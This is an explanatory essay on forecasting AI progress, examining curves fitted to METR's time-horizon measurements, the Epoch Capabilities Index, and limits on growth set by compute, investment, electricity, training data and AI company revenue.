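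Forecasts of when AI will match people across the board can't be graded yet, but they have moved back and forth. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how many experts pushed their dates later during 2025, partly because AI agents were too unreliable to be useful. Claude Opus 4.5 then convinced many programmers that agents worked, and opinion swung back within about two months. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a first general AI system moved from around 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026, so the expected wait barely shrank over those nineteen months.

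Wiblin thinks the swings in mood had little to do with the underlying progress. He relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks and shows AI advancing two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. Other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. He says that people kept predicting AI progress was about to stall and that it never did. Alexander gives first place in his hall of fame to one such prediction, a logistic curve that researchers fitted in 2026 to the lengths of tasks AI can complete.

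Wiblin also gives an example of careless extrapolation. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, after several months of growing at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that pace, it would equal the whole world's output by early 2028, a projection Wiblin presents only to show how extreme the recent growth was. The same pace would have brought revenue to about $100 billion by the end of July. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported a little over $65 billion. The company was still growing very fast, but the extrapolation had failed within about two months.

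Brooks (2018), *My Dated Predictions*, attached dates to predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. Brooks has scored them every January since, keeping a public record for longer than most people in the debate. Many of the predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Such a forecast can fail only if progress is faster than he expected, so it is a fair test of whether he underestimates technology. However, it would still count as correct if such a robot took until 2100.

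He started from the premise that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first successful demonstration. The forecasts that proved too slow in the 2022 tournament were about test results, which AI developers can improve without waiting for customers, regulators or infrastructure. A forecaster can therefore be too pessimistic about AI's future test results and too optimistic about how soon people will use it for the same work.

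## Curves fitted to measured AI capability

Forecasters most often extrapolate the AI trend in METR's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Researchers have fitted exponential, logistic and super-exponential curves to the same few measurements. Results from AI systems released in 2026 refuted one of the logistic curves and were also much better than METR's original exponential predicted.

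### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Paid professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the length of each of these tasks is the average time of the successful attempts. AI agents then tried each task about eight times.

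For each AI, the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the length of a task and h the AI's time horizon, the estimated chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A task of length h gives a chance of one half. The length that an AI completes 80 percent of the time is usually four to six times shorter than h. If it is five times shorter, b is about 0.86, and the AI will complete only 20 percent of tasks that are five times longer than h.

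This curve is also an S-curve, but it relates success to task length rather than time. To find the trend over time, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against each model's release date. Horizons doubled every 207 days, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. This exponential fitted closely, while a linear curve and a hyperbola fitted badly.

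They chose not to fit a logistic curve to the trend because, with only 12 frontier models and no sign of levelling off, they thought a plateau was "essentially impossible to predict". The FAQ in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, gives the same reason but also calls the logistic a poor fit. That description is misleading, because a logistic with a distant ceiling fits early data about as well as an exponential does.

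Much of the criticism of METR concerns how long its time horizons are, but a forecast depends mostly on how fast they grow. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that many of the tasks are unrealistic, partly because a program can score them. Kwa and colleagues found that agents performed worse on messier tasks, but success rates rose about as fast on those as on tidier ones. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. A one-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only a few minutes of an experienced employee's work.

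An error in the measured time horizon shifts a forecast less than a similar error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and calculated when AI would reach a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours. That date would come 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

### The trend in 2026

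METR enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January 2026 and found that recent models were improving faster than the original trend. How much faster depends on where the trend starts. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results on a public dashboard, lists a doubling time of about 188 days since 2019 and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, gives a doubling time of around 3.5 months for the newest models, or tenfold growth in a year.

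A true exponential has the same doubling time whatever the start date. METR's data therefore depart from a single exponential, but because growth has sped up, not slowed as critics of exponentialism expect. As with the long computing series, growth may have accelerated gradually or switched once to a faster rate, in this case around 2024.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. The correction shortened recent horizons by up to 20 percent. At one doubling every four months, that equals less than six weeks of progress.

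A bigger problem was that METR was running out of hard tasks. To measure a 20-hour horizon, researchers need many tasks of about that length, including some that the AI fails. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

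When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above that level were unreliable. METR also excludes such models when it fits the trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows the same rule in its own projections. Excluding them is sensible, but it means the fitted trend cannot show whether growth slowed or accelerated beyond 16 hours.

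In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On these figures, growth had not slowed.

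For the update, METR also tested AI models on work that requires judgment, and the results were much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking answers automatically, which is much harder for a choice of research direction. The horizon could therefore keep doubling on checkable tasks while judgment improves slowly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is already growing, because data from inside OpenAI show task lengths rising far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend imply.

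### A logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, preprint, February 2026) is the most direct attempt to show that METR's data follow an S-curve. It fits a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, the last released in November 2025. The inflection point falls on 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth had already begun to slow.

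METR had measured horizons of 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. The curve's inflection point falls between these two values and is at half the curve's ceiling, so the ceiling must be roughly four hours.

They also fitted several more complex curves and compared the errors. Horizons are in minutes, so the square root of the mean squared error gives the size of a typical miss in minutes:

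| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 min |
| Two logistics multiplied | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 min |
| Two flexible splines multiplied | 512 | 23 min |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,875 | 54 min |

The single logistic fits much better, but this is weak evidence that it is the right curve. An exponential is the limit of a logistic as its ceiling goes to infinity, so if both are fitted to minimise the same squared error, the logistic can never fit worse. The exponential was also at a disadvantage here because METR fitted it to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas the table measures errors in minutes.

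Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, several of their curves have more parameters than METR's, and they call the comparison "not fair" because the fitting methods differ. They say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they want to show how fragile the forecasts are rather than make their own. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a much bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

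### Why fitting hours favours the latest models

The early date of the inflection point owes much to the decision to fit the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. Suppose a curve misses each of three models by the same 10 percent. This is how much each miss adds to the total that the fitting procedure tries to minimise:

| Model | Horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
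|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 0.00001 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 0.16 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 137 minutes | 188 | 0.009 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the error on GPT-5 counts more than a thousand times as much as the error on GPT-4. A curve could overestimate GPT-2's horizon tenfold and barely change the total error. The fit therefore depends on the few models from late 2024 and 2025, and almost any curve looks fairly straight over such a short period. A logistic is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the procedure places these models there.

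There is a case for giving recent models more weight, since they are more relevant to the next few years than GPT-2 is. But this method treats the longest horizons as the most accurate, when they are the least accurate. METR's error bars have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction, and they have widened as models became too capable for the tasks. An error of that size is a few minutes on a horizon of 4 minutes, but it can be more than two hours on a horizon of 137 minutes. Logarithms suit such errors because they give equal percentage errors equal weight.

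### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues' second model has a more interesting justification. They think progress came from two technologies, each following its own S-curve. The first is the base model, which developers improved with more data and larger networks. The second is reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The two multiply, because reasoning is of little use without a capable base model:

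horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

Here c and g are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. In the fitted model, the base component reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning component would reach its own on 6 June 2026. Progress would then level off without another breakthrough.

They support this with a theorem about a simpler product of k logistic curves, whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

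f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

In this formula, σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, x is time, and the spacing α is at least 2. Well before its inflection point, each component grows at a proportional rate of about 1. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the product of k components first grows at a rate of about k. The rate falls by about 1 each time a component flattens, so with three components it goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. By the last inflection point, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling.

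This is Kurzweil's succession of S-curves with a fixed number of curves. The final plateau follows from that assumption, because a product of quantities that each have a ceiling must have a ceiling too. The theorem also predicts that growth slows each time one of the quantities flattens, long before the last one does, but METR's horizons grew faster after 2024. The fitted model can accommodate this because its reasoning term switches on partway through, while the theorem has no term that switches on later.

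### What the 2026 models refuted

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, roughly three times the single logistic's ceiling. Mythos Preview followed at 16 hours or more. METR's larger set of tasks explains only a small part of the gap, since it raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. Ge and colleagues also had earlier evidence that the ceiling was too low, because METR had published an estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Their list of models ends just before that one.

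This forecast, the first in Alexander's hall of fame, is consistent with Sandberg and colleagues' finding that estimated inflection points tend to fall close to the present.

METR's original exponential also predicted poorly. With a doubling time of 207 days, it reached 167 hours in mid-2029, which implies about 2.6 hours in February 2026. Opus 4.6's result was more than four times as long. Ge and colleagues' product of two S-curves stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so it was also far too low. Kwa and colleagues had mentioned that growth since 2024 might be faster, and that faster trend proved much more accurate.

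The 2026 models therefore refute a plateau at around four hours and an inflection point in mid-2025. They are compatible with a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, because that curve would still be close to an exponential. They also don't refute the idea that progress depends on a series of breakthroughs and will stop when the breakthroughs do. That idea would be hard to refute, because its defenders can add another S-curve each time progress continues. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how much growth each can provide.

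### AI 2027 and growth faster than exponential

Other forecasters have argued that horizons will grow faster than exponentially, mainly for a reason given by Kwa and colleagues. An AI that could do every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone builds such an AI, the horizon must go from finite to infinite in a finite time, which is impossible under exponential growth.

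The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* turned this into a formula. In its super-exponential version, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T, all the doublings together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The next table shows how long it would take to reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) from two starting points.

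| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 38 months | 25 months |
| 15 seconds | 61 months | 32 months |

A starting horizon 60 times shorter delays the exponential forecast by almost two years, but the super-exponential one by only seven months. It doesn't change the date when the super-exponential curve reaches infinity. A physicist who blogs as titotal made this one of the main points of a long critique in June 2025. The super-exponential formula would predict superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start, so most of the forecast came from the assumed shape of the curve. Titotal also thought the forecasters had given too little reason for choosing that shape.

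The criticism is right about the formula, but it doesn't refute the argument from infinite horizons. That argument implies that doublings must get faster at some point if AI is to match experts on tasks of every length. It doesn't imply that doublings are already getting faster, or that each will take 10 percent less time than the last. The AI Futures Project has since built a new model, in which changing the corresponding setting can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

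METR's data offer little help in choosing the setting. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to results up to GPT-5.2. Each describes the growth of an underlying ability, which rises by a fixed amount whenever the horizon doubles. They fitted about equally well, but gave very different average dates for two future horizons:

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
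|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. His estimate of that date barely moved from the one he had assumed before looking at the data, so the measurements contained almost no information about it. One of METR's researchers replied that the alternatives would probably fit worse if Moss included models back to 2019. Moss added them and found that the curves still fitted about equally well, although none of them fitted a kink in the trend well.

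The newest results don't settle the question either. Starting from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, a constant doubling time of four months gives about 33 hours in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, the figure would be about 62 hours. The reported 40 hours, a working week, is closer to the exponential projection, but METR's usual margin of error covers both projections.

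### Human time and difficulty for AI

All these curves rest on the assumption that the time a task takes people is a consistent measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, then compared that estimate with how long the task took people.

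Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can do 3-minute tasks can therefore reach 30-minute tasks with a fairly small improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, even though both steps multiply the horizon by ten and look the same size on METR's graph. The paper's method was better than a version of METR's at predicting success on tasks not used to fit it, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

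Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, so the steady rise on METR's graph doesn't depend on human time being a perfect measure of difficulty. But the match suggests that METR may have been measuring a general ability at software tasks and expressing it in hours.

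Forecasts depend on the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI continuing to hold for tasks much longer than those METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should. If 1,000-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 100-hour tasks, a minor improvement could make the horizon jump tenfold. If they are much more difficult, the horizon could stall while AI keeps improving at the same rate. Someone looking only at the horizon could mistake the jump for an explosion in AI capability and the stall for a plateau.

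Measurements of how long humans take are also less certain for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on expert estimates for 29 percent of the tasks because it had no usable human times. In a comment on Moss's analysis, a statistician who works with METR recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who completed them.

### Benchmarks with a maximum score

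Like the chess program's chance of winning, a benchmark score capped at 100 percent can follow an S-curve while ability grows steadily. Ge and colleagues agree with METR that such scores can't show whether growth is exponential. METR's own formula gives an example. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, b is 0.86, and a benchmark consists entirely of 8-hour tasks:

| Month | 0 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
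|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (hours) | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Score | 5% | 14% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 86% | 95% |

The score follows a logistic curve exactly, with its inflection point in month 20. Between months 32 and 40 it rises by only 9 points, although the horizon quadruples just as it did in the first eight months. It would be wrong to cite the flattening score as evidence of a slowdown, or the steep middle section as evidence of an explosion.

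The score curves of real benchmarks differ in how sharply they bend. If the questions are all about equally hard, scores can go from near zero to near the maximum in a short time, whereas a mixture of easy and hard questions spreads the rise over several years. Mistakes in the answer key can also keep scores below 100 percent. The time horizon has no formal maximum, but METR's tasks impose one, because they can't measure how much more an AI could do once it solves nearly all of them. That is why METR's estimates became unreliable above 16 hours.

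### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI avoids the cap in its Epoch Capabilities Index by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that harder benchmarks can track progress once models approach the maximum score on older ones. Unlike the time horizon, the index doesn't express ability in a familiar unit such as hours.

Epoch found that the best score on the index grew by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Growth since then has been close to linear. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the rate from September 2024 to September 2026 at 14 points a year.

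A straight line on this index is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons, so critics can't cite it as proof that progress is not exponential. The index uses the same kind of statistics as Nguyen and Fithian, whose ability scores rose steadily while METR's horizons multiplied. The line also doesn't support the claim that progress has kept accelerating, since continued acceleration after 2024 should have bent it upwards. The public record looks more like one change of pace followed by two years of steady growth.

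Unreleased models may be changing that. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and published a report in November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), capability on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the internal models rule that out.

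METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The period of faster growth is only a year long, too short to tell a lasting acceleration from another one-time change of pace like the one in 2024.

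## Limits on compute, money, power and data

Measurements of AI capability can't show when progress will slow, but the inputs to that progress have more definite limits. Much of the recent improvement has come from exponentially growing amounts of computing power, or compute. If the biggest technology companies kept raising their spending at the 2026 rate, their spending would exceed the world's economic output within about ten years. Growth in inputs therefore has to slow, and forecasts depend on when it does and how much AI progress slows with it.

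### How fast the inputs are growing

The table shows yearly growth as estimated by Epoch AI. A factor of 2 means doubling every year.

| Input | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total computing power | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4× |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | August 2024 to June 2026 | 3.3× |
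| Electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 3× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2024 to October 2026 | 2.5× |
| Capital spending of five large cloud companies | Mid-2023 to early 2026 | 1.7× |

Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 for the first figure, and has little data on closed models trained since early 2025. Spending can grow more slowly than compute because AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year.

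Growth in the chip supply has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the 2025 shortage to memory and to packaging, the step that joins a chip's parts together.

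OpenAI has grown faster than the chip supply by using more of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own, their share after n years is

20% × (4/3)^n

This share reaches 40 percent after 2.4 years and 80 percent after 4.8. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it after 3.4 years. From then on, they could grow no faster than the industry that supplies them.

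### What 77 percent a year adds up to

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware (2026). Most of the money goes to data centres and the chips inside them. The next table extends that growth rate, assuming that world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows 5 percent a year, including inflation.

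| Year | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ($ trillion) | 0.7 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 12.6 | 39 | 219 |
| World output ($ trillion) | 120 | 132 | 146 | 153 | 169 | 195 |
| Share | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.9% | 8.2% | 23% | 112% |

The world invests about a quarter of its output, including what it spends on houses, roads and factories, and by 2033 these four companies would need nearly all of that investment.

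No company's spending can grow faster than the world economy forever, so the fastest growth it could sustain permanently is about 5 percent a year in these terms. Spending can grow faster for a while if its share of world output rises. If it reached 2 percent of output in 2036, it would have grown by about 18 percent a year, and if it reached 5 percent of output, by about 30 percent a year. Even in the second case, with chips improving at their usual rate, each year's spending would buy only 1.7 times as much compute as the previous year's. AI could raise the limit by making the world economy grow much faster, but a forecaster who assumes this is assuming much of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

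Cash is a nearer limit. Using financial reports from the same four companies and Oracle, Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing by 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by 23 percent. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, and Microsoft would be the last to reach it, in 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

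All five companies were still profitable, and they can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder. Analysts who expected restraint in 2026 were wrong, and their average forecast for AI investment that year rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. But spending that depends on outside investors can stop growing as soon as they lose confidence, long before it reaches any limit set by world output.

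### Power, and whether scaling can reach 2030

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and projected 945 in 2030. That growth, about 15 percent a year, is far slower than anything in the first table, partly because most data centres did not run AI. The world can generate that much electricity, but connecting several gigawatts to one site within a few years is harder.

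Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each. When they made that forecast, all AI data centres in the United States had a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI expects slower growth, to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

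Epoch AI has studied twice whether training compute can keep growing until 2030. In 2024, it examined power, chip production, data, and the delays that arise when huge numbers of chips exchange results, and concluded that fourfold yearly growth could probably continue. That would allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. The largest known run so far, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ from there takes 400-fold growth, or 4.3 years if compute quadruples each year.

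Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) again finds that the trends in compute, investment, data and energy can continue. It lists a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Both studies mainly show that physical limits don't make a slowdown before 2030 necessary. Epoch's May 2026 article is more cautious about the economics, and says compute growth at the current pace "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". It doesn't predict an abrupt stop in growth, because companies would still add chips every year even if they stopped raising their spending.

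### Why slower compute growth matters

AI developers need multiplied compute for steady gains. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord describes the scaling law for language models this way: to halve the remaining error in a model's predictions, a developer needs a million times as much compute. This corresponds to

error = k × C^(−0.05)

where C is compute and k is a constant.

| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
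|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining error | 100% | 89% | 79% | 63% | 50% |

If compute grows fivefold a year, halving the error takes 8.6 years. If spending stays flat and only the chips improve, by 30 percent a year, it takes 53 years. Ord grants that the law has held over a vast range of compute, but calls the relationship itself "pretty bad".

The law doesn't predict how useful a model with half the error would be, and small reductions in error have brought large gains in what models can do. Ord's argument about cost is stronger. Developers have also improved AI with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and with longer reasoning. Both methods use more and more compute. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, but not in 2026, because compute already on its way would still bring gains. So the strong results of 2026 don't refute him.

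A more formal version comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a paper whose third author works at METR. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement may make the next one harder to find. When compute has grown steadily for some time, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to it, so

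growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. The growth rates are logarithmic, which means that a fall from fourfold to twofold growth a year cuts the rate in half. Suppose horizons double every four months while compute quadruples every year, and start from the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. The formula then gives:

| Compute growth per year | 4× | 2× | 1.3× |
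|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the horizon | 4 months | 8 months | 21 months |
| Time to reach a working year (2,000 hours) | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 9.9 years |

The last column again assumes flat spending and better chips. A slowdown in compute growth would bend the trend and cause long delays, but it would not impose a ceiling.

For their own forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They project that this slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

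Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share training methods. Time horizons, most estimated from other benchmarks, rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with some levelling off at the top. They consider this consistent with the model but not decisive.

The acceleration in METR's trend is harder to reconcile with the paper's model. If horizons grow in proportion to compute, their faster growth since 2024 should have come with faster growth in compute. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, close to the long-run pace for training. Reasoning methods may have raised the return on each unit of compute, in which case c is not constant. This makes the 2033 date unreliable but does not refute the general point that compute matters. The paper also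 leaves out research labour, and so assumes that AI researchers could not speed up progress without more compute.

### Running out of text

Developers train language models mostly on text written by people, and the supply grows slowly. A rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 gives the amount of text that makes best use of a given amount of compute. If C is the number of operations and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), then roughly

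D = √(3.3 × C)

Training with a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text. A training run as large as Grok 4's would need about 40 trillion tokens if all its compute went to learning from text, and the run Epoch considers feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

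*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, combines this limit with the financial one. It forecasts that natural text will run out around 2029. At about the same time, companies will no longer be able to afford the current growth in compute unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Compute would then grow three to four times more slowly, and matching the gain of the six years after ChatGPT could take 20 to 25 years.

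Developers can make the supply of text last longer by training on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would be enough for the 2030 run, but not for a run with a hundred times more compute.

Another reply is that AI can produce its own data. A model can attempt millions of programming or mathematics problems, and developers can train it on the solutions that pass an automatic check. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that this mostly brings out abilities the model had already learned from text, rather than creating new ones. The rise in time horizons from about two hours in 2025 to a reported working week in 2026 makes that view doubtful for software, but it is still plausible for work that requires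 judgment, where METR found AI much weaker.

Better methods can also learn more from each token. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research arguing that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, so data need not become a bottleneck. People learn to reason from a tiny fraction of the text a language model is trained on, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible, although nobody knows how to build it. Data therefore looks like a weaker limit than money, at least until 2030. In a METR note on the paper, two of its authors write that they don't find the evidence overwhelming for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including data and compute.

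### Whether AI revenue can pay for more compute

Proponents of continued scaling expect AI to finance its own growth, because better models earn more money, which buys more compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures are unaudited run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year.

| | Start of 2024 | Start of 2025 | Start of 2026 | August 2026 |
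|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate ($ billion) | 2.1 | 6.5 | 30 | 105 |

The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then grew 3.5-fold in about eight months. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its share. Growth may have slowed during 2026, since the total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

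Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 gives firmer figures. Its annual accounts, which US rules require an auditor to check, show revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports. Companies don't have to audit half-year figures, so these are best treated as unaudited:

| Anthropic ($ billion) | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
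|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.3 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in its own valuation. On these numbers, the proponents' reply has held up well for the company, whose revenue went from half its compute bill to almost twice the bill in a year.

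Anthropic's future spending commitments are much larger. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $441 billion. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (Indian Express, 2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of it conditional. The higher figure averages about $81 billion a year, two and a half times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic can afford that if revenue keeps growing even moderately, but it would be in trouble if revenue stalled.

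Across the industry, revenue is still well below investment. You and Bye cite an estimate that generative AI was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, less than a quarter of what the four big technology companies planned to invest. The comparison is rough, because some of that investment serves other businesses and data centres last several years. If investment kept growing by 77 percent a year and AI revenue tripled every year, revenue would catch up in under three years, at a little over $3 trillion. If revenue only doubled every year, catching up would take nearly twelve years, and investment would exceed world output before then. The current growth in spending therefore makes sense only if revenue keeps growing at a rate that companies of this size have almost never sustained.

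You and Bye leave open whether it will. They compare 2026 with the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year and then slowed to threefold. Coding agents may have caused a similar spurt. If each new ability attracts its own wave of customers, total revenue could follow a series of S-curves, and nobody knows how many are left.

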